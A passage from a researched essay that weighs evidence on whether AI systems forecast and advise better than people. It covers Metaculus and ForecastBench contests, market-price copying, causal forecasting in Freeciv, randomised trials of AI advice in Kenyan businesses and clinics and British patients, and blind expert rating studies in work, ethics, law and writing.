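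Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and 17 entries were above them on a preliminary leaderboard by July. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, but only one remained there in April, after more questions had resolved. However, the institute's analysis suggests that the early rankings are fairly stable.

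The comparison still relies on forecasts that thirty-nine superforecasters made in July 2024 on a single set of questions. The AI systems have answered different questions since then. The institute adjusts for differences in question difficulty, but acknowledges that its extrapolation gets less reliable with time. It has planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

Within days, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute had compared constantly improving machines with a snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their answers as news comes in, and randomised trials have found that teams beat individuals. The company also doubts that the market questions test much judgement. One of the institute's examples was whether Messi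 would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which someone with a sports database could largely answer.

The objection about teamwork is sound, but it understates the strength of the baseline. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, a post from October 2025, made the opposite complaint, that it was unfair to compare one model with the median of a whole crowd. The superforecasters didn't talk to each other, but combining their forecasts still averaged out their errors. Cassi AI's system gets the same benefit because it combines several models.

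### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus offers a better answer to Good Judgment, having repeatedly tested bots against current human forecasters. In spring 2026, it gave ten professionals, chosen for their records on the site, three days for each question. They could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots could not see. The opposing team was the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions.

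For a yes/no question that turns out yes, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the bots' probability and h is the professionals'. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the bots assigned 0.7 and the professionals 0.9, the score is 100 × ln(0.7/0.9) ≈ −25.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
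| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The professionals led all four contests in 2024 and 2025, three of them clearly. The bots showed no steady improvement over that period, then nearly closed the gap within a year. An average of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome roughly 82 per cent as much probability as the professionals did, and an average of −1.25 means about 99 per cent as much.

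With only 99 questions, the spring data are consistent with either a modest lead for the professionals or a small one for the bots, and Metaculus stresses that this is not a tie. The professionals had the better forecast on 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot. In Cunningham's terms, the bots as a team came close to the medium bar (the people's combined answer), but no single bot reached the strong bar (the best single person).

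Metaculus notes that the professionals also use language models, so a bot that matches them may be matching people who had help from an AI system. Metaculus also cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, made forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate.

These live contests are stronger evidence than the backtests behind most earlier claims that AI had caught up. In a backtest, a model forecasts events that have already happened, using only information from before them. This restriction is hard to enforce, because a search engine may return an article with the wrong date or the model's training data may include the outcome. In one such backtest, a model had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 questions, slightly better than a human crowd's 0.0952. Without Platt scaling, which the researchers had not applied to the crowd's forecasts, the model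 scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, a separate seasonal competition with about fifty questions. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's system came third. In July, Astral Codex Ten reported that forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer Cup. A bot won it on 5 September, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports the first two places.

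The winner was Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. Hindustan Times points out that he beat four start-ups with more than $15 million in combined funding. This suggests that much of the skill comes from the language models that anyone can rent, although better research programs also help. Metaculus estimated in spring that a good research program improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models.

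The Cup's result is more dramatic than those of the contests against professionals, but it is weaker evidence. The people who enter are not necessarily the world's best, and luck matters a lot over a few dozen questions. Having many bots compete also makes it more likely that one of them gets lucky. Telling the Future compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, even though its author works with one of the leading competitors. Whether the systems will now pull ahead or level off, as some researchers expect, depends partly on how much of the remaining error is avoidable.

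### Are the systems copying the market?

ForecastBench gives its contestants the price for each market question from ten days before their forecasts are due. A system could do well by repeating that price, which already reflects the judgement of everyone who bet. Good Judgment cites the institute's earlier finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, where 1 is the maximum.

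*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, measured how much seeing the market price improves models' forecasts. It compared ForecastBench's two runs of its own basic models on the same questions, one with the price and one without. The benchmark converts Brier scores to an index on which perfect forecasts earn 100 and answering 50 per cent every time earns 50. The models typically scored only 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9, so the models' own reasoning made the forecasts slightly worse.

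Dominus then compared the Brier scores of 527 forecasters with the market's on the same questions, using 423,396 forecasts. With so many forecasters, some would beat the market by luck. After Dominus corrected for this, 442 had done worse than the market and none had reliably beaten it.

Two came close. Cassi AI's system scored −0.0220 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median was −0.0173 (p = 0.017), and both would pass the usual test without the correction. Dominus thinks it is fair to leave the correction out for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is persuasive for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's human reference from the start, but less so for Cassi AI, which attracted attention because it was already doing well on the same leaderboard.

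The test in the analysis is also a little harder than its summary suggests. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price that forecasters "were handed", but the scores compare them with the price on the day the forecasts were due, which none of them had been given. This newer price was more accurate than the one they had seen, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843, so a forecaster could improve on the price it saw and still fail the test. By a rougher comparison with the older price, about a quarter of the entries on the leaderboard had added something.

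People saw the market prices too, and one superforecaster wrote that the price of 36 per cent seemed about right. But superforecasters may have made better use of the prices than language models did. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) estimated how much information each forecaster added beyond the price. Superforecasters added more than ten times as much as leading language models, which added almost none and had not improved on this measure in two years. The paper is a self-published preprint, and its estimate for superforecasters comes from a single round in 2024.

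The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and superforecasters at predicting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the system matched the market, on which it relied heavily by its own account, and superforecasters did better. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100 per cent, the market put it in the low 90s and the AI system had dipped below 90. That gave the superforecasters a Brier score of 0 and the system roughly 0.01, a difference so small that it would take many such decisions to establish that the superforecasters had better judgement.

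The best reply to the charge of copying is that some systems make money by betting against the market, which they could not do by copying it. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and that FutureSearch's portfolio there had grown by 6 per cent since June. But people who lose money this way rarely publicise it. Alexander adds that an AI system can search hundreds of small markets a week for mispriced bets, while a person would need hours for each. Its profits could therefore come from speed as much as from better judgement of any one question.

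A client who only wants an accurate number may not care whether it came from a market, but most questions people seek advice on, such as whether their own firm should launch a product, have no market to copy. For those questions, the basic models' score of 51.5 is discouraging, although they also lacked news and research tools. The Metaculus results are more encouraging because the bots there could not copy the professionals. However, a bot that searches the web may still find a betting price on the same subject.

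### Forecasts that advice depends on

A minister considering a vaccine mandate mainly wants to know how many people will die next winter if she imposes it and how many if she doesn't. The questions in ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests rarely compare the outcomes of different decisions in this way.

A conditional forecast gives P(Y | X), the probability of event Y if event X happens. It can be scored only when X occurs, so tests need many more questions. For a second post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander talked to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, who had tried AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The staff expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

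Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who has to make a decision. Suppose that in 40 of 100 possible futures the economy is already weak when an election comes. The opposition wins in 30 of these 40, because voters are unhappy, but in only 15 of the other 60. Suppose that whoever wins, a recession follows 80 per cent of the time if the economy was weak and 20 per cent of the time if it was strong. Then the chance of a recession if the opposition wins is (30 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.2)/45 = 60 per cent, and if it loses, (10 × 0.8 + 45 × 0.2)/55 = 31 per cent. Both figures are correct, but they differ only because the opposition wins more often when the economy is already weak, and the election result itself has no effect on the chance of a recession.

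A voter or minister needs the causal forecast, P(Y | do(X)), which is the probability of Y if somebody brings X about. In the example, it is 44 per cent whichever side wins. One way to estimate it is to make separate forecasts for weak and strong economies, and for every combination of other relevant facts. Ten yes/no facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but feasible for a machine. At least one company does something like this, according to Alexander, but nobody has studied how well it works. As with bail decisions, the obstacle is that we can observe only one of the two outcomes.

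*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested language models' forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The researchers stopped each game at turn 60, gave the models a long report on it and asked them to forecast its state between 30 and 210 turns later. To test causal forecasts, they copied the saved game and made one change, either switching a civilisation's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. They told the models about the change, let the altered game continue and scored the forecasts against what happened.

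All nine models in the main comparison forecast the altered games better when told about the change, but the average gains were small, between 0.013 and 0.062. In a separate trial, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360 when it was told about the switch to a republic. It would have scored 0.25 by answering 50 per cent to every question. With a condition that had no content, its score was 0.165, so the errors seem to have come from misjudging the effects of the new government rather than from the conditional wording.

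On ordinary questions about the game, the nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 at a range of 30 turns and 0.264 at 210, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50 per cent every time. They had no trouble reading the reports, since they made almost no mistakes about the current state of the game.

The experiment can't yet show how AI compares with good human forecasters. Its only human participants were ten members of the public, who answered 24 questions and did no better than a forecast that treats every range of outcomes as equally likely. The computer-controlled players also follow fixed rules, unlike real governments. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which introduces a later test based on the same game, warns that good scores on the test do not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

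The same research team found a more specific weakness in long-range forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), models had to give a range of possible values instead of answering yes or no. Each forecast's score is ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz, where F(z) is the probability the model gave to a value of z or less, y is the actual value, and 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. If an epidemic has 400 cases, a model that was sure of 1,000 and one that was sure of a million are equally wrong about whether there would be more than 500, but the second scores far worse over all thresholds.

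When forecasting furthest ahead in Freeciv, models with greater general capability did better on yes/no questions (the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.45) but worse when asked for ranges (−0.42). To find out why, the researchers generated 50 artificial epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until an intervention brought them down. The correlation was −0.62 for these epidemics, but +0.61 when cases grew linearly before the fall. The more capable models were better at spotting accelerating growth, so they projected it further past the point where it stopped.

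The results were similar on real data for Covid-19, American house prices and hyperinflation, and for 1,339 measles seasons in American states between 1928 and 1962. The effect did not appear for influenza, whose cases grow less explosively. Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the problem for Covid-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models could usually identify the crisis when asked. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them but still extended the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

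These models had little or no time to reason about the real data and could not search for more, so a complete forecasting system might avoid such mistakes. In the spring contest on Metaculus, the bot team did better than the professionals on numerical questions, though there were only 27. But ForecastBench has so far used only yes/no questions, where such mistakes hardly show. The institute plans to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026.

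Forecasts over years or decades are even harder to test, because researchers would have to wait that long for the results. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic told Hindustan Times that human judgement is still better over periods of years, but good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check. Alexander says the ideal experiment would remove all information about recent events from a model and have it forecast them. Telling a model to ignore information it already has doesn't work. In one experiment that Metaculus cites, Brier scores differed by 52 per cent between models that were told to ignore the information and models that didn't have it.

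Forecasters, both human and artificial, have been particularly bad at predicting the progress of AI itself. In early summer 2026 they gave AI about a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten, and OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. One such miss proves little, but forecasters had underestimated AI year after year. Alexander had also asked two systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and FutureSearch gave it 1 per cent and Preseen 2.2 per cent. He was hoping for such a treaty and decided not to believe them, because he thought the question was too unlike those on which they had proved themselves. He admitted that this looked bad, but neither system has a record on similar questions that could show he was wrong.

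## Does following AI advice lead to better results?

An adviser can predict well and still leave a client no better off, because the client has to describe the situation, understand the answer, tell good suggestions from bad ones and then act. AI systems can do very well when researchers score only the systems' own choices, but the average benefit to the people they advise has usually been too small to detect. The people in these comparisons have mostly been ordinary practitioners or members of the public, so the studies provide little evidence about the best human advisers.

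### Picking ventures

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested whether language models could pick promising business ventures. It used 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money to new products. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended and were still collecting pledges. Every prediction was based on the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out the money raised so far. The researchers put the predictions in a public archive before the results came in, so hindsight could not affect them as it can in a backtest.

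Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, and ranked the projects by their number of wins across the 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers made the same comparisons, three each, and the researchers combined their choices into a single ranking. Three investors also ranked all 30 projects on paper. They were filmed and used no software.

The main score was Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of projects and d is the number of places between a project's predicted and actual rank. Rearranging the formula gives the root mean square of d, a measure of the typical size of a miss. The last column of the table is the money raised by the five projects that a judge ranked highest, divided by the money raised by the five that actually did best.

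| Who ranked the projects | Rank correlation | Typical miss, in places | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 6 | over 83% |
| The best of the three investors | 0.45 | 9 | 50% |
| The 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 11 | 85% |
| The worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 12 | under 50% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 12 | 19% |

Gemini put 79 per cent of the pairs in the right order, and the best investor managed 67 per cent. (The paper also gives the investor's figure as 60 per cent, but 67 fits a correlation of 0.45 better.) Gemini's lead over the managers was very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor missed the usual standard of 0.05 (p = 0.063). Gemini was the best of about twenty models, but most of OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result does not depend on one lucky model.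 In a second round with 26 new projects, the same models were again among the strongest, but no people took part.

On the money measure, the managers did as well as most of the good models. They ranked the list badly as a whole, but many of their mistakes were about which of two mediocre projects would do slightly better. The amounts raised ran from $10 to $481,926, and the largest project raised more than a third of the total. Someone who only wanted to back the winners would have lost little by asking the managers. A measure that depends on so few projects is more exposed to luck, but closer to what an investor cares about.

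When Csaszar and colleagues averaged Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. This doesn't prove that the investor knew nothing useful, because an equal average gives the less accurate ranking as much weight as the more accurate one. They acknowledge that people and models might do better if they worked on the forecasts together.

The best model met both Cunningham's medium and strong bars, but only relative to the three "investors" in the study, who were students or recent graduates of a highly ranked business school and had worked in fields such as venture capital, banking and consulting. As the researchers point out, no one knows who the world's best judge of ventures is, so the model could not be tested against that person. An experienced investor would also want to meet the founders and try the product, which a 500-word summary doesn't allow.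 Kickstarter pledges show what the public will pay for in advance, but don't go as far as showing whether a business will last.

### Advising people who run businesses

Nobody invested money based on those rankings, but a trial in Kenya did measure what happened to businesses whose owners could ask an AI system for advice. Nicholas Otis and colleagues describe the trial in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They recruited 640 entrepreneurs, whose businesses ranged from farms and restaurants to clothing shops and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School. For five months, a randomly chosen group could consult a business mentor on WhatsApp powered by OpenAI's GPT-4, while the others received a standard business guide, as Delecourt, one of the researchers, explains in an early summary.

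The researchers could not detect any average effect of the assistant on revenues or profits. However, it made results nearly 10 per cent worse for owners whose businesses had been doing badly at the start, and may have improved them by more than 15 per cent for owners who had been doing well.

Both groups seem to have asked similar questions and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues trace the difference in results to which suggestions the owners carried out. This suggests that the assistant gave enough good ideas for capable owners to profit from, but also enough unsuitable ones to hurt owners who could not tell them apart, even though those owners most needed good judgement from an adviser.

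The human baseline was a written guide, so the trial can't show how the assistant compares with a good business consultant, or even an average one. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A newer model would probably make fewer bad suggestions, which should help the weaker owners most, but nobody has repeated the trial with one.

### Advising patients

The most detailed evidence of how people fail to benefit from good advice comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios in which somebody falls ill at home. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever they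 would normally use at home, which for most people meant a web search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned one only about 69 per cent of the time, and the participants included one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of their final answers. People without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one. All the groups chose the right course of action about equally often, roughly 43 per cent of the time.

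The first loss occurred largely because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the model away from other explanations. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

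The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were right. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 39 per cent were right, which is hardly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. The owners of struggling businesses in Kenya seem to have had the same difficulty.

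On their own, the models chose the right course of action in only 56.3 per cent of cases, so better communication alone would not have produced excellent decisions. Newer models may ask better questions before they answer, but developers would need to test this with real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models acting as patients, the scores were higher and only weakly related to the human results.

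The study used test scenarios with an answer key rather than cases of real illness. Three doctors agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others listed the relevant conditions. The human baseline was members of the general public with a search engine, so the study did not test whether a model can outdo a doctor.

People do act on AI advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 2,302 people, run for the UK's AI Security Institute. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5 per cent of the control group. Among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62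 per cent said they had followed it.

After three weeks, their well-being was no better than that of the people who had chatted about hobbies. It had been slightly worse immediately after the conversation. General well-being is a crude measure of whether advice helped that soon, since someone who had decided to retrain as a nurse would probably not have found a course yet. The trial also did not compare the AI with a human adviser, so a friend or counsellor might have done no better.

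The trial also shows why satisfied users are poor evidence that advice works. Participants who followed the model's advice reported larger gains in well-being than those who didn't. The same was true in the hobby group, where the gains were if anything larger. People who act on advice may already have been ready to change something.

### Advising clinicians

Professionals should be better than patients at describing symptoms and spotting a bad suggestion. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system with clinicians in 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a Kenyan company. The clinicians there are mostly clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to work with the system and 51 to work without it. The system, which ran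 on GPT-4o, read the clinician's notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice on diagnosis and treatment. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, this was one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves results for patients.

The researchers counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered some other harm, such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0 per cent).

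After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the AI system, reversing the unadjusted result. This was probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23 per cent of the AI group's patients but only 9 per cent of the others. The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer to one more. The system may therefore have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

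The system would have looked like a clear success if it had been judged by ratings. Family doctors who reviewed 2,000 of the records rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly, and the odds of an appropriate plan were 71 per cent higher. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study by Penda and OpenAI, covered nearly 40,000 visits to the same company's clinics. Physicians who checked the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who used the system. Better decisions should eventually lead to healthier patients, but most people who visit a clinic recover regardless of what the clinician decides, so any improvement would be hard to detect within two weeks.

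The clinicians also ignored much of the advice. The doctors examined 1,000 cases in which the system had shown a red signal, and considered its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92 per cent of them. The clinicians followed it fully in 19.5 per cent of these cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The doctors considered the clinician's response justified only 28 per cent of the time.

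Following the advice more often would not necessarily have been safer. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from the clinics' use of such a system in 2024. It found harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of them ended up in the clinician's final notes. In 118 other visits, the system's advice led clinicians to remove a risk from their first notes. So the system probably did more good than harm, but clinicians did not reliably reject its harmful recommendations.

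Penda's clinical officers are the right baseline for a Nairobi clinic deciding whether to pay four cents a patient for the system. But the trial can't support a claim of superhuman medical performance, because it didn't compare the system, or a clinician using it, with an experienced physician.

### Why such evidence is scarce

The Kickstarter tournament was easy to score because all 30 projects went ahead regardless of the predictions. Most advice changes what happens next and, as with bail decisions, nobody sees what the rejected option would have led to.

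In a study published in *NEJM AI*, researchers gave 20 language models the notes from 200 medical visits and compared the care the models recommended with the physicians' plans. The models' plans cost an average of $314 per visit and the physicians' $97, mainly because the models wanted more tests, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans*. Nearly a fifth of the models' plans agreed with clinical guidelines and included something the physician had missed. But nobody carried out the models' plans, so the study can't settle whose plans were better, or show how many of the extra tests would have found a disease and how many would have wasted the patient's time.

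A randomised trial gets round this by comparing groups, but it needs far more cases than most people expect. Suppose that decisions of some kind succeed 50 per cent of the time and that good advice would raise this to 55 per cent. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the advice. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5 per cent (in a two-sided test, which allows for harm as well as benefit). The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that does exist, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. In this example, n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475)/0.05² ≈ 1,560, or about 3,120 cases in all.

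Detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many cases. If the advice raised success to 60 per cent, 384 cases in each group would be enough, but a rise to 51 per cent would take about 39,200 in each. A hospital chain might find that many patients, but no company makes even 3,120 comparable acquisitions, and no government passes that many comparable tax reforms.

All this assumes that everyone follows the advice. If only half do, and the rest get no benefit, the rise is from 50 to 52.5 per cent instead of to 55, and the trial needs about 6,260 cases in each group, four times as many.

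Rare outcomes make a benefit even harder to detect. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial for about 9,000 patients, enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Halving failures would be a large effect for software that clinicians are free to ignore. Confirming the smaller effect they actually estimated, from 2 per cent to 1.5, would take about 10,800 patients in each group, before allowing for the fact that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The researchers had assumed that this similarity would require 50 per cent more patients, which brings the total to about 32,000. They later calculated that detecting modest changes in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and decided not to extend the trial.

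Waiting for results also means testing old models. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had access to GPT-4, and the trials with patients, clinicians and people seeking personal advice all relied at least partly on GPT-4o. Developers had released much stronger models by the time most of the results appeared. If a strategic decision took five years to show results, the model would be obsolete long before anyone knew whether its advice had been good.

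A trial comparing AI with the best human advisers would be harder still, because the difference to detect would probably be smaller. Suppose an outstanding consultant raised her clients' success rate to 55 per cent and an AI system raised it to 57 per cent. The trial would need about 9,700 clients in each group, and the consultant would have to advise everyone in her group herself.

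## What does it show when experts prefer an AI's judgement?

Trials of advice take many cases and a lot of time, so most claims of superhuman judgement rely on a smaller, quicker test. Raters compare an answer by a person with one by an AI system, without knowing which is which, and say which is better. One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, lists several results of this kind. In one study, actors playing patients exchanged messages with either a primary care doctor or Google's medical model, and doctors rated the model higher on 28 of 32 characteristics.

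AI systems now win many of these comparisons, even when the raters are experts. A win shows only that the raters liked the answer more. One group of researchers also checked whether the answers experts preferred were better, and their findings did not support the experts' preference.

### Professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of everyday professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task came with the files needed to do it and took a person about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation compared the human's work with the models', usually spending more than an hour on each comparison.

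The graders rated work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as better than or equal to the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. They preferred the professional's work in the other 52.4 per cent. OpenAI's own models had been improving roughly linearly from one release to the next, so models from 2026 have probably passed 50 per cent.

Two graders who compared the same pieces of work agreed 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Ignoring ties, graders would agree about this often if each independently picked the better piece 82 per cent of the time (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70). On that assumption, a model whose work was always better would still win only 82 per cent of comparisons. A win rate also doesn't measure how much better the winning work was. A model could win most comparisons narrowly and lose a few badly because it made up figures, which all the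 models sometimes did.

Some of what the graders rewarded had little to do with judgement. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and a prompt that included instructions to check its layout and avoid wordiness raised its win rate by five percentage points. The tasks also came with full instructions, so somebody had already decided what needed doing. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, the models did worse.

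Each model competed with one professional per task, so the human benchmark is close to the average person in the field, which is the standard for Cunningham's weak grade. Nobody compared the models with the best available accountant or engineer, or with a team.

### Moral advice

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University, answers readers' moral dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Danica Dillion and colleagues had 900 Americans rate his advice and GPT-4o's on 50 of these dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the raters considered the model's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

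These raters were members of the public, who might miss a subtle flaw that a philosopher would catch. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) therefore added business students and a panel of academics and clergy. They used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have seen Appiah's answers. They also showed the model one of his replies so that it would write in a similar style.

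| Raters | How often they preferred GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 59.6% |
| Business students | 51.3% |
| Academics and clergy | 55.5% |

Only the public's preference for the AI was clearly more than chance. Just 11 experts made this comparison, so the true rate at which experts prefer the AI could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. When raters scored single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale, GPT-4's advice averaged 0.11 points higher than the respected ethicist's. That difference is well within the range of chance, so the raters found the two roughly equally useful.

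A rater who sees one reply to one phrasing of a question also cannot tell whether another phrasing would have produced different advice. PsyPost reports on an experiment in which language models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people do. They were also biased towards answering "yes" or towards answering "no", which people were not, so rephrasing a question could change their advice. Maier, one of the researchers, warns that advice can look compelling without being sound.

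### Legal decisions

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) compared decisions instead of asking for ratings. They gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Its four versions varied in how sympathetically the file portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court had followed precedent, the earlier rulings courts are supposed to respect. The judges responded to sympathy but not much to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had, and none of the changes Posner and Saran tried in its instructions made it behave more like a judge.

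According to a Washington Post commentary quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the result shows "either the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom". Posner and Saran lean towards wisdom. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the chatbot Claude drafted and they lightly edited, they reason that if experienced judges are better than students, then resembling students is a weakness in an AI. This argument depends on the assumption that experienced judges are better. Experience may teach judges when a rule would produce injustice, but it may also teach them to indulge their feelings about a defendant, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

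A later experiment, on which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute, is easier to interpret. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that AI models applied the rules consistently and without error, while human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Misreading a fact is a mistake on any theory of judging, so the models were better at this part of the job.

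Law also has a blind rating study, led by Julian Nyarko of Stanford. Sixteen professors from 14 law schools wrote 40 questions like those first-year students ask about contracts, and both the professors and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered them (ABA Journal, *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*). The professors then judged the anonymous answers in nearly 3,000 comparisons and preferred the AI's 75 per cent of the time (Stanford Law School, *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*). They also flagged the AI's answers as misleading or harmful far less often than their colleagues' (Stanford University, *AI outperforms law professors in blind study*, 2026).

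This study is probably the best evidence from ratings that an AI system can outdo specialists, because the raters knew far more than the questions required and could recognise a wrong answer. Its abstract, reproduced in the University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026), describes law as a test of fields that "hinge on judgment". But professors can reliably grade answers for first-year students because they already know what those answers should contain. They would have more trouble grading an opinion on a question that divides the country's highest court.

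### Literary writing

In literature, the result depended on who the raters were. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. The writers and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then judged pairs of passages, but no writer judged their own work.

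At first, the models had only the instructions and examples that the writers received. The researchers then trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors and repeated the comparison.

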